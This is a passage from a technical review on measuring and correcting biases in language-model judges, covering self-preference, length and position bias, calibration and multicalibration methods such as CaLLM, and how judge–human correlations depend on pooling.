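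Awuni and colleagues show what happens when quality is left in. They write the support that judges from family j give to answers from family c as

support = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the general strength of the answers and γ_jc is the extra support from this particular judge. The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. Because the four values of b add up to zero, as do the four values of γ for each judge, this comes to 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff) for family f. Strength is thus part of the measure, which had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability. Keeping the answers fixed and comparing judges leaves 4/3 × γ_ff, and the correlation with ability falls to −0.24. All four families still favour their own, by 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

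The team also fitted logistic models that controlled for quality, style, length and task category. With these controls, the coefficient for belonging to the same family rose slightly, from 0.270 to 0.301. Adding human labels on a smaller set moved it from 0.370 to 0.382. Logistic coefficients can rise like this when controls are added, even without confounding, so the increases mean little. It is more informative that the coefficient did not fall sharply, although the human labels are a noisy measure of quality because the two raters often disagreed.

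When Awuni and colleagues also controlled for how predictable the judge found each answer's text, the coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The favouritism remains just as much of a concern. If judges favour their relatives' answers because the text is familiar, predictability is a mediator, and developers whose rivals benefit are just as disadvantaged. The team rightly calls the fall descriptive rather than causal. It also found that the choice of judges changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that weighted every family equally.

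*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses slices for the same purpose. Its measure is a ratio that exceeds 1 when a judge favours its own output. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical one. Predictability therefore can't fully explain the preference on coding, though little preference remains on medical questions. On coding, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its own. However, the judge reports recognition after reading the answer, so the answer's quality may influence that report, and these slices may differ in more than recognition.

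*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the earlier evidence. Many studies measure self-preference on questions where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, because the answer's quality can't justify a vote for it. But a model that answers a question wrongly often can't recognise the right answer either. A judge that voted at random would choose its own worse answer half the time, regardless of who wrote it.

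To allow for this, the team replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question that was also worse than the alternative. They then subtracted the probability that the judge voted for the substitute from the probability that it voted for its own answer. They applied the test to 16 models and nine datasets, using the procedures of four earlier studies. The results for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, include the following.

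| Judge | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 |

The correction reverses the apparent effect of size. By the uncorrected measure, the larger Qwen models are less biased, but the small models' high scores came mostly from guessing. After the correction, the three smallest models show no self-preference, and among the three largest, self-preference increases with size.

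Roytburg and colleagues conclude that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, that 44% of the experiments should have shown no bias or negative bias, and that half lose statistical significance. The paper's abstract instead gives 89.6% as the share of self-preference covered by the results that remain significant, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the general pattern. The figure also pools very different results. The reduction was more than 100% for two small judges on a reading-comprehension test, but only 47% for Gemma 2 and for the largest Qwen model on AlpacaEval, so the average doesn't justify discounting a large judge's measured self-preference by nine tenths.

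The substitute answers are an imperfect control because, although both answers are worse than the alternative, one may be nearly right and the other absurd. They may also be wrong in different ways. A judge that calculates a sum as 7 will vote for its own 7 and against another model's 8 because 7 matches its calculation. The excess that remains after the correction therefore mixes preference for an author with agreement about content.

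Yang and colleagues tried to hold quality fixed by selecting pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. This works well only if the scores are accurate. Suppose a model's answers have an average true quality of 8, its rivals' answers average 6, and half of the variance in scores within each group is noise. Among answers that scored 7, the model's would have an expected true quality of 7.5 and its rivals' 6.5. A stronger model that judged such pairs fairly would therefore seem biased towards its own answers, and a weaker one would seem biased against its own.

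Other recent results differ on how much favouritism remains once quality is taken into account. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges rated selections made by themselves and by other models. On average they preferred their own, but this preference disappeared after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and for two judges that gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good from bad. The preference still varied a lot between judges, so an average near zero does not show that any particular judge is unbiased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares where a judge ranks its own answer with where outside judges rank it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did. The gap was largest for the two GPT judges, although their answers came only second and fourth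 in overall quality.

### Changing one feature of an answer

An experimenter can avoid some of these difficulties by editing an answer and having the judge assess it again. Both versions then share the same prompt, domain and author, so no hidden difference between long and short answers can confound the result.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, use this method in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 biases. For each bias, they took 500 human-labelled comparisons and added one irrelevant feature, such as an invented citation, a more confident tone or a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. A strong model then checked the edited comparisons, and the team discarded those in which the better answer had changed. They tested 18 judges. They treat ordinary mistakes, such as missing an arithmetic slip, as a separate problem from bias, such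 as changing a verdict because of a fake citation.

To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues count only the comparisons that the judge got right before the edit. Selecting comparisons by their outcome can itself create an apparent effect. Suppose a judge has a random 80% chance of being right on each comparison. If it repeats the comparisons after an edit that has no effect, it will still be right on about 80% of them overall, but it will be wrong on about a fifth of those it first got right. Measured only on those, the harmless edit appears to lower accuracy by 20 points. Real judges are less random than this, and the comparison between types of bias may still be sound, but testing a meaningless edit of similar size would show how much of the change is noise.

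In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) replaced a few words with synonyms to make it harder for judges to recognise their own answers, and self-preference fell. It came back when they removed most of the stylistic differences between the two answers. They suggest that models can recognise their own work by its meaning as well as its style. The result would also fit a judge that favours answers that share its opinions, since rewording an answer doesn't change the opinions in it.

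An intervention can show that a feature changes the verdict, which slicing the data can rarely do. It does not show how much the feature matters in ordinary use, because that depends on how often real answers have it and in which domains. It also misses any bias that no one thought to test. Few edits change only one thing. Lengthening an answer, for example, usually adds information, and the model that checks edits for unintended changes may share the judge's bias toward longer answers.

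### Adjusting for what nobody recorded

Statistical adjustment needs no edits. A method from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) models scores or preferences as a function of features of the grader, such as whether it is human, and of the answer, such as its length and which model wrote it. A single analysis can therefore estimate several biases, with a margin of error for each. Like slicing, the method can only adjust for what the team recorded, and adding mediators to the model causes the same problem as slicing by them.

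A judge's verdicts alone may not be enough to separate bias from quality. If the best systems also write the longest answers, a judge that rewards quality and one that rewards length will make the same choices. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which tested 15 judges, concludes that a correction based only on comparisons is an assumption rather than an estimate. How safe that assumption is depends on the correlation between quality and the feature in question. The paper's remedies are trusted reference answers and paired designs.

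Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) attempt such a correction for panels of judges. Their method, *CARE*, starts from the way in which the judges' scores vary together. It takes the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores and writes it as

S − L

where S holds direct links between particular judges, which should be few, and L holds the influence of a small number of hidden factors on many judges. One of these factors should be the quality of the answers, and the others may be length, style or habits that the judges picked up from the same training data. The method then weights the judges' scores by how strongly each judge reflects quality.

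The mathematics can recover the hidden factors under certain conditions, but it doesn't identify which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume by default that it is the strongest factor. If the judges' scores depend more on length than on quality, the method will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges whose scores depend most on length. Zhao and colleagues propose using a small set of human ratings as a safeguard when the assumption is doubtful.

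Two of CARE's creators later explained this limit formally. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) consider scores of the form

x = uq + vc

where q is quality, c is an irrelevant feature, and u and v describe how each judge responds to them. If q and c are independent and vary equally, and u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, exchanging the roles of quality and the irrelevant feature gives exactly the same distribution of scores. No amount of data on the judges' agreement can then identify quality.

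To solve this, the team combines the statistics with edits. They change the formatting, length or presentation of some answers while trying to preserve their quality, have the same judges score both versions, and subtract the scores. Quality cancels out, so the difference contains only the effect of the irrelevant feature and noise. The method then shrinks the judges' scores along the directions in which the edits moved them most, and favours weights that are insensitive to the edits but still distinguish between answers.

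Suppose lengthening an answer raises judge A's score by two points and leaves judge B's unchanged. At half strength, the method halves A's scores before combining them with B's. This halves A's response to quality as well as to length, because the same score reflects both. If the edits that lengthen answers also happen to improve them, the method will treat some of the judges' sensitivity to quality as bias and remove it.

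VoirDire did better than CARE on 11 of 12 datasets. The gains were usually modest.

| Dataset | Measure | Simple average | CARE, best version | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Average error (lower is better) | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| SummEval | Average error | 0.753 | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| Chatbot Arena | Accuracy (higher is better) | 55.1% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| MT-Bench | Accuracy | 61.3% | 59.4% | 62.4% |
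| CivilComments | Accuracy | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% |

On MT-Bench, both versions of CARE did worse than a simple average of the judges. This would be expected if the strongest factor the judges share there is not quality, though other explanations are possible. Shin and Sala chose the edits and settings on a validation set, so their method uses some outside information. All the judges had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger judges may share different biases.

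### False bias from a bounded scale

Audits of judges often rely on a difference in differences. The auditor takes the judge's score minus the human score for one group of answers, subtracts the same quantity for another group, and attributes the remainder to favouritism. Equal leniency toward both groups cancels out only if it raises their scores by the same amount, which it may not do on a scale with a maximum, because high scores have less room to rise.

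Suppose a judge would score every answer one point higher than people do, on a scale of 1 to 5. People give a weak system's answers 2 and 3, and the judge gives them 3 and 4, so the average difference is +1. People give a strong system's answers 4 and 5, but the judge can only give both 5, so the average difference is +0.5. The audit finds half a point of favouritism towards the weak system, although the judge treats both systems alike. The audit therefore reports self-preference that does not exist if the weak system is from the judge's model family, and may miss real self-preference if the strong system is.

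Acceptance and win rates behave similarly, even when none of them reaches the limit. If a judge's leniency adds the same amount to the log-odds of accepting every answer, it might raise one system's acceptance rate by 23 points, from 50% to 73%, and another's by only 6, from 90% to 96%. Splitting the data by domain will not remove this artefact and can add to it, because the judge has less room to raise scores in domains where people give high scores.

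*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of peer review, shows how hard it can be to rule out explanations other than favouritism. It compares LLM-assisted reviews with human-written reviews of the same papers. The assisted reviews gave ratings that were higher by 0.340 for LLM-assisted papers and by 0.244 for other papers, a gap of 0.096 (p = 0.058). Comparing reviews of the same paper removes anything about the paper that affects both reviews equally, but not a tendency for reviewers using an LLM to be more generous to papers with low human ratings. If LLM-assisted papers are weaker on average, that tendency could produce the gap without favouritism.

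A Tobit regression models the scale's limit directly by treating a top score as "at least this much". In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a survey experiment on attitudes to policy risks, the treatment raised the share of participants choosing the maximum by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on seven questions. The Tobit estimates of the effect were larger than the ordinary ones, as expected if the scale had cut some responses short. The correction depends on an assumption about how far responses would have gone past the maximum.

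Ranks are another option, because a generous judge and a strict one can produce the same ranking. The medical study used ranks as its main measure for this reason, and the order of the judges by self-preference changed when it used scores instead. But ranks also have a maximum, so a judge cannot raise its own answer if the outside judges already put it first. Claude Opus had the best answers in that study but only the fourth-largest self-preference, at 0.97, which may be too low for this reason.

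Auditors can also check whether an effect persists among scores that aren't close to the limits of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that judges lowered their scores when they saw an earlier score for the same work. If the maximum score had caused this shift, the shift should have disappeared for work that started well below the maximum. The paper found that scores away from the maximum still fell by an average of 0.23 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.10 to 0.34).

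## The case for correcting the judge group by group

Suppose an AI judge assigns each of its verdicts a 70% chance of matching the human one. People agree with 90% of its verdicts on coding and 50% of its verdicts on writing, and the test has equal numbers of each. The judge is calibrated overall, but its confidence is 20 points too low on coding and 20 points too high on writing. A team that manually checks every verdict with confidence below 60% would check none, although half of the verdicts on writing are wrong.

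Separate figures for the two domains would reveal this error. A team can also correct it, so that the judge's output becomes 90% on coding and 50% on writing. The correction lets the team see which verdicts to trust, though the judge's verdicts on writing are still no better than a coin toss.

### One correction for all domains

The usual methods of calibration adjust all of a model's probabilities in the same way. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks tend to be more confident than they are accurate, and compared several remedies. Platt scaling, an older method, fits two numbers, a and b, to a set of labelled examples:

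corrected probability = σ(az + b)

Here z is the model's score before the function σ converts it to a probability. For a judge that states its confidence in words, z is the logarithm of the stated odds. Temperature scaling sets b to zero and a to 1/T, which leaves only T to fit. Guo and colleagues found this simpler version surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. If a judge is right 80% of the time when it states 95%, a temperature of about 2.1 lowers 95% to 80% and 70% to 60%.

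Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of a model's predictions, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so it cannot change the model's accuracy. When a judge chooses between two answers, a probability above 50% stays above 50%. Platt scaling also shifts the scores, so it can change some verdicts. This helps if the judge tends to prefer the answer shown first.

Neither method can improve the judge in the opening example. Both use only the score, which is the same for coding and writing, so any correction that lowers it for one also lowers it for the other. The best output either method can produce is the 70% that the judge already gives.

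### A correction for each slice

A team can instead fit a and b separately for each domain, which solves the problem in the example. This works well with a few slices that do not overlap and have plenty of labels. But every comparison has a domain, a difference in length and an order of presentation. Ten domains, three length categories and two orders make 60 combinations, so 1,000 labels spread evenly leave only about 17 for each.

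The team could avoid such small cells by fitting one set of corrections by domain and another by length. Each verdict would then have two corrected probabilities, with no obvious way to combine them.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration gives each case a single probability that is calibrated for many overlapping groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent a form of discrimination. A lender might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the lender's predictions are calibrated for the community, but its creditworthy members still cannot borrow.

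The definition starts from a collection of groups and a tolerance α. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every predicted probability v,

|average true probability among members of S with prediction v − v| ≤ α

The definition allows exceptions for a share α of each group, because some predictions may apply to too few people to check.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a procedure for reaching this state. It divides each group's predictions into narrow bands and compares the average prediction with the average outcome in each band. If the gap exceeds a set tolerance, the procedure adds it to every prediction in that group and band, and it repeats the check until no such gap remains. In the invented example below, the judge again starts at 70% for every verdict, and the groups are coding, writing, long answers and short answers.

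| Kind of answer | Share of data | People agree | Start | After correcting domains | After correcting lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, long | 40% | 90% | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| Coding, short | 10% | 70% | 70% | 86% | 70% |
| Writing, long | 10% | 70% | 70% | 54% | 70% |
| Writing, short | 40% | 50% | 70% | 54% | 50% |

People agree with 86% of all coding verdicts and 54% of all writing verdicts, so the procedure first moves the predictions to those values. Because coding and writing are now in different bands, it checks their long answers separately. It raises the prediction for long coding answers from 86% to 90%, which makes the average prediction for coding too high until the procedure also corrects the prediction for short ones. The procedure has to repeat its checks because correcting one group can introduce an error in another.

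The procedure must eventually stop, because every correction reduces the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. If a group and band contain n cases with an average gap of δ, adding δ to each prediction changes the total squared distance by −2nδ² + nδ² = −nδ². In the example, the average squared distance falls from 0.032 to 0.0064 and then to zero. If every correction exceeds 0.1 and applies to at least 5% of the cases, each one lowers the average by at least 0.0005. An initial prediction of 50% for everyone has an average squared distance of at most 0.25, so the procedure can make no more than 500 corrections. This calculation assumes exact averages, but the paper proves a similar limit for estimates.

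The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. Suppose long coding, short coding, long writing and short writing answers are equally common, and people agree with 90% of verdicts on long coding and short writing answers but 50% on the other two. A judge that always gives a 70% chance of agreement is calibrated for coding, writing, long answers and short answers. If the collection contains only those four groups, the procedure corrects nothing, although the judge is off by 20 points on every combination of task and length. A team that wants the guarantee to cover long coding answers has to include them as a group.

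In theory, adding groups requires few extra labels, because the number of labels in the paper's guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups and strict tolerances increase that number much more. Halving the share of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. These figures are for a worst-case guarantee, so a team may need far fewer labels in practice.

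Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration need not make a good predictor much worse. Its average squared error rises by less than 6α, where α is the tolerance. But a tolerance of 0.05 allows an increase of up to 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 error of a predictor that always gives 50%. Their proof also shows, however, that if the correction changes the predictions a lot, it improves them.

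### Finding the groups automatically

Companies have been slow to adopt multicalibration. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) blame the need to list the groups by hand, the computing power needed to run the procedure on large datasets and the risk of making predictions worse. MCGrad, which most of the team developed at Meta, needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains a series of small decision trees on these features and on the model's current prediction. Each branch of a tree adjusts the predictions for one region of the data, such as young users with predictions above 80%.

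The adjusted predictions become an input to the next round. MCGrad stops when another round would increase the error on labelled data it has set aside. If the first round would increase that error, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged. In live tests on 27 models at Meta, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. It also reduced calibration error on 86% of more than 120 other models. These models made predictions for Meta's products and had far more data than most teams have for checking a judge.

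Multicalibration isn't always worth the extra step. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested it on tables, images and text in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They found that models that were already calibrated tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, and that ordinary calibration sometimes fixed calibration within groups as a side effect. Multicalibration could help uncalibrated models and large language models. One reason for the mixed results is that a separate correction needs its own labels. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmarks on which ordinary calibration left smaller errors within groups than reserving some of the data for a multicalibration step.

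### CaLLM

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to AI judges that choose between two answers. Its method, CaLLM, starts from the judge's stated probability that people prefer the first answer. For any group of comparisons, it defines bias as

bias = largest value, over all confidence bands, of |average of (human choice − judge's probability)|

where the human choice is 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise. The bands are ranges of the judge's probability, such as 60% to 70%. Without them, errors could cancel within a group. If people prefer the first answer 70% of the time, a judge that states 90% for half of the comparisons and 50% for the other half has an average error of zero, but a bias of 20 points. Because this definition ignores the sign and takes the worst band, it reveals errors that a mean difference hides, but it doesn't show whether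 the judge is too generous or too harsh.

CaLLM recognises groups in text using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a passage. It subtracts the embedding of the second answer from that of the first, compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers, and passes these to MCGrad along with the judge's probability. MCGrad then searches for regions where the judge is wrong, so users don't have to specify in advance that length or model family matters.

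Subtraction removes much of what the two answers have in common and leaves mainly their differences. This suits biases such as length, which depend on the difference. It may be less suitable for domains, because two answers to a coding question are both about code, so their difference may contain little information about the subject. A team worried about coding should probably add a coding label to the inputs.

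### What the embeddings miss

The CaLLM team proves an upper limit on the bias that remains in any group after correction. For each confidence band, the limit is

[ατ + P(band) × (λφ + ψχ)] / P(group and band)

and the overall limit is the largest of these values. The term ατ is the error that approximate multicalibration allows, where τ reflects the size of the group and the judge's uncertainty. The rest is the price of working with embeddings instead of the groups themselves:

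- λ measures the part of the judge's error that the embeddings can't predict, and φ the part of group membership that they can't predict.
- ψ measures how poorly the trees reproduce the part of group membership that the embeddings do reveal, and χ limits the error still visible in the embeddings.

The products matter more than the separate terms. If the embeddings capture the judge's errors well, the correction can work even when they do not predict group membership. This seems to have happened on one of the test datasets, where the trees predicted the order of the answers correctly only 50% of the time, no better than chance. CaLLM still reduced the position error from 12.3% to 2.8%.

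If the embeddings capture neither, the bias remains. The proof uses a case much like the opening example. A judge always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, but people prefer it more than half the time in one group and less than half the time in the rest. The judge is calibrated overall, but if the embedding is the same for every comparison, no correction based on it can separate the group from the rest.

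The team can solve this problem by adding a column that records whether each comparison belongs to the group. φ and ψ then become zero, and the limit shrinks to ατ / P(group and band). The limit is still looser for rare groups. Since τ is at most half the square root of the group's share of the data, the limit for a group with share p that falls entirely within one band is at most α / (2√p). This is α for a group with a quarter of the data and 5α for a group with 1%. Rare groups also have few labels, so the correction is less certain.

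### Tests on five datasets

The main judge in the tests was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, which also supplied the embeddings. The team fitted the correction on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times and keeping comparisons with the same prompt on the same side of each split. To measure the error, the team added up the differences between human choices and the judge's probabilities over every range of confidence and took the largest total. They reported the result for the worst group on a percentage scale adjusted for size. An error of 20 points in a narrow range of confidence adds little to this measure, so a result of 5% doesn't mean the judge is within 5 points everywhere.

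The table gives the errors for length, where the groups depend on which answer is longer.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Human labels | No correction | Platt scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | More helpful answer | 22.5% | 18.6% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | Users' votes | 16.2% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| PPE | 10,200 | Users' votes | 16.1% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
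| RewardBench | 3,000 | Verified correct answer | 13.1% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | Majority of raters | 16.2% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

CaLLM reduced the error on every dataset, but by 75% on the largest, PKU, and only 17% on the smallest, MT-Bench. The correction used about 59,000 human labels for PKU and nearly 570 for MT-Bench. Many teams that check a judge have only a few hundred labels, so MT-Bench may be the best guide to what they can expect.

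Across the paper's datasets, CaLLM reduced error relative to the uncorrected judge by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best of four methods designed for particular biases, such as asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results, achieved median reductions of 36%, 22% and 31%. Results varied widely between datasets. For model family, the reduction was 84% on ArenaExpl and 1% on MT-Bench.

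CaLLM has one advantage in the comparison with those four methods because some of them do not use human labels. Platt scaling had the same labels as CaLLM, and the paper's results for each dataset give the following median reductions.

| Bias | Platt scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 57% | 64% | 76% |
| Length | 21% | 60% | 75% |
| Model family | 37% | 46% | 51% |

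CaLLM did better than both Platt and temperature scaling in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias (PKU has no information on model family). Correcting by group made a large difference only for length. For position and model family, a single correction for all comparisons achieved most of the improvement, probably because the judge was overconfident almost everywhere, which produced errors in every group. On ArenaExpl, the uncorrected errors were almost identical for position (16.1%), length (16.2%) and family (16.1%).

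The choice of groups also matters. The team tried two other multicalibration methods with groups formed by clustering the embeddings, as described in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). On the PKU data, these methods did about as well as CaLLM on position but left length errors of about 17% and 18%, compared with 5.6% for CaLLM. Clusters of similar text are unlikely to separate comparisons by which answer is longer, while MCGrad's trees search for the regions where the judge is wrong.

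CaLLM can also correct the judge on groups that nobody named. The team divided each dataset into 1,000 groups based on embeddings of the prompt and both answers, which is closer to a division by domain. The largest error fell by a median of 52%, compared with 25% for the best of the four specialised methods. Part of this fall probably comes from removing general overconfidence too. On MT-Bench, CaLLM was only 1% better than the best alternative, a difference well within the margin of error.

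After correction, the team found no strong evidence of error in 12 of the 14 combinations. The two exceptions were length on PKU and ArenaExpl, where the samples were large enough to detect small errors. The three MT-Bench results passed with errors of 12% to 13%, and they had also passed before the correction. Each of those tests had only about 140 comparisons, too few to detect any error that wasn't very large.

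The results were similar with another judge, Qwen2.5-7B, for which CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 combinations. On ArenaExpl, that judge's position error fell from 41.0% to 6.8%, and to 2.4% when the team named the groups. CaLLM also works with judges whose internal workings are hidden. With embeddings from a separate small model, it did better than the best specialised method in 10 of 14 combinations, though the length errors were larger on all five datasets.

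### When correction also raises accuracy

A correction changes a verdict only if it moves the judge's probability across 50%. In the opening example it changes none, because 90% and 50% are both at least 50%, so the judge becomes better calibrated but no more accurate. The CaLLM team proves that when verdicts do change,

gain in accuracy ≥ average of |2 × new probability − 1| over the changed verdicts × their share − remaining calibration error

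Suppose the correction reverses 10% of the verdicts and assigns each new verdict a 65% chance of being right. If these probabilities are exact, 6.5% of all verdicts go from wrong to right and 3.5% go from right to wrong, a gain of 3 points that matches the formula (0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03). If the remaining calibration error is larger than 3 points, accuracy might fall. The proof also requires the correction to be calibrated separately for comparisons where the judge originally chose the first answer and those where it chose the second.

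In the tests, average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 75.6%. The gain was largest on RewardBench, from 86% to 93%, and smallest on MT-Bench, from 79% to 81%.

The group-wise correction may not account for all of the improvement. Temperature-scaled scores were 1.4 points more accurate than the uncorrected ones, although temperature scaling can't change which answer a judge prefers. The two sets of scores must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in how they treated ties or answer order. CaLLM's gain over temperature scaling was 3.2 points.

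The embeddings may also contain information about quality that the judge's verdicts don't reflect. Because CaLLM is trained on thousands of human choices, it may partly predict human preferences itself as well as correct the judge. If so, the accuracy gain is a poor measure of how much bias the judge had, though this is not a drawback for a team that wants the most accurate verdicts. Training a predictor on the embeddings alone would show how much the judge contributes.

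### Correcting a failure rate stratum by stratum

A team that only wants to know how often its system fails doesn't need to correct each verdict. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate from a small set of answers labelled by both people and the judge, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. As in the pooled correction for sensitivity and specificity, there are three unknowns: the failure rate, the share of real failures that the judge flags (its true positive rate), and the share of good answers that it flags by mistake (its false positive rate). The pooled correction estimates the judge's two rates first and then solves for the failure rate, whereas maximum likelihood estimates all three together by choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable.

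Shen and colleagues add a constraint on the estimates of the judge's true and false positive rates. For each rate, they use the labelled answers to calculate a range that has a 75% probability of containing it, and they allow only estimates within that range. If people find 40 failures and the judge flags 32 of them, the range for the true positive rate is roughly 71% to 86%. With ten times as many labels, it narrows to about 78% to 82%.

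Constraining the judge's error rates to a plausible range is an attempt to get some of the extra precision that would come from knowing them exactly. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, the system fails half the time, and there are ten judge-only answers for every human label. By the paper's formulas, the judge's verdicts reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate by 34% if the team has to estimate the error rates, and by 79% if it knows them exactly.

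But if the team fixes the error rates at wrong values, more data won't remove the bias in the estimate, and the gain in precision will shrink as the data grows. When failures are rare, the false positive rate matters most. For a system that fails 5% of the time, a small mistake in the false positive rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the true positive rate. Ranges based on the data reduce this risk because they narrow as labels accumulate.

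The stratified version divides the answers into strata and estimates the failure rate and the judge's true and false positive rates separately in each. It then averages the failure rates, weighting each by its stratum's share of the answers. If the labelled answers are a random sample, the unstratified estimate is close to correct in large samples, so the benefit of stratifying is precision. Suppose 5% of the answers fail in one half of the data and 35% in the other. Human labels vary less within each half than across all the answers, which alone reduces the variance of the estimate by 14%. Estimating the judge's error rates separately in each half can reduce it further.

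The team tested the method on two tasks, grouping the answers by the judge's confidence into strata of about equal size.

| Task | Judge | Reduction in squared error without strata | With strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of a classifier of toxic comments | LLaMA-3.1-8B | up to about 9% | up to about 23% |
| Rate of unsafe answers by Alpaca-7B | LLaMA-3.3-70B | about 9% | over 30% |

The reductions are relative to strong existing methods, including PPI++, and are largest with few human labels. A 30% reduction in squared error is equivalent to having about 43% more labels, though it reduces the typical error by only about 16%. In artificial data with two strata, the stratified version helped most when the judge's error rates differed between the strata. It was not always the best method, particularly when the permitted ranges were too wide.

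If the strata were domains instead of confidence levels, the same method would give a failure rate for each domain, such as coding, which confidence strata can't provide. The team could also replace the weights with a target mix of domains. But failure rates may vary less across domains than across confidence levels, so the gain in precision could be smaller. Each domain also needs enough human labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, unless the team borrows information from other domains.

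### Human labels and causes

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If raters favour longer answers regardless of quality, a perfectly corrected judge will too. In the PKU data, people recorded which answer was more helpful and which was safer, and the CaLLM team used the helpfulness labels. A correction fitted to the safety labels might move the judge in the opposite direction whenever the more helpful answer is the more dangerous one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfairness in the data.

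*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a method that estimates and corrects errors in each group using imperfect labels, without a separate set of clean ones. The researchers knew how the imperfect labels in their artificial test data arose, but a team that collects preferences rarely knows exactly how its raters' choices depart from quality. If the team assumes the wrong relationship, the correction could add new errors.

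A group's error also doesn't reveal its cause, as the CaLLM paper notes. Suppose a judge overstates its confidence by 20 points on coding and not at all on writing, and 80% of long answers are about coding while the rest are about writing. Long answers then show an average error of 16 points, although length has no effect on the judge. Subtracting 16 points from the judge's confidence on every long answer corrects the average, but leaves confidence 4 points too high on long coding answers and makes it 16 points too low on long writing answers. Grouping by domain as well would prevent this error, but the team has to suspect that domain matters or have features that reveal it.

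## Whether correlation depends on which systems and which human raters are pooled

The same AI judge can have very different correlations with human scores, depending on which systems wrote the answers and which people rated them. Developers often use this correlation to sum up a judge's accuracy, and readers tend to mistake a high correlation for a property of the judge alone.

### Four correlations from one table

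Suppose three systems answer three prompts, and a human rater and an AI judge score every answer out of 20. Each cell of this invented table gives the human score first and the judge's second.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4, 4 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |
| System B | 5, 3 | 6, 6 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |
| System C | 6, 8 | 7, 5 | 8, 8 | 7, 7 |

There are four common ways to correlate these scores.

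| Level | Calculation | Correlation | If prompt 3 were easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| System averages | Correlate the three pairs of averages | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Within each prompt | Correlate the three pairs of scores for each prompt, then average the results | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| All outputs at once | Correlate all nine pairs | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Within each system | Correlate the three pairs of scores for each system, then average the results | 0.00 | 0.95 |

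This judge ranks the systems perfectly, but its scores don't show which prompts a system handled well. It would work well for a leaderboard but wouldn't help find one system's weak spots. The correlation within each prompt matters most to a team that generates several answers to each prompt and keeps the best.

The last column assumes that the rater and the judge both give 6 more points to every answer to prompt 3. The judge is no better at comparing answers to the same prompt, but two of the four correlations rise, one of them from 0 to 0.95.

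### Easy and hard prompts

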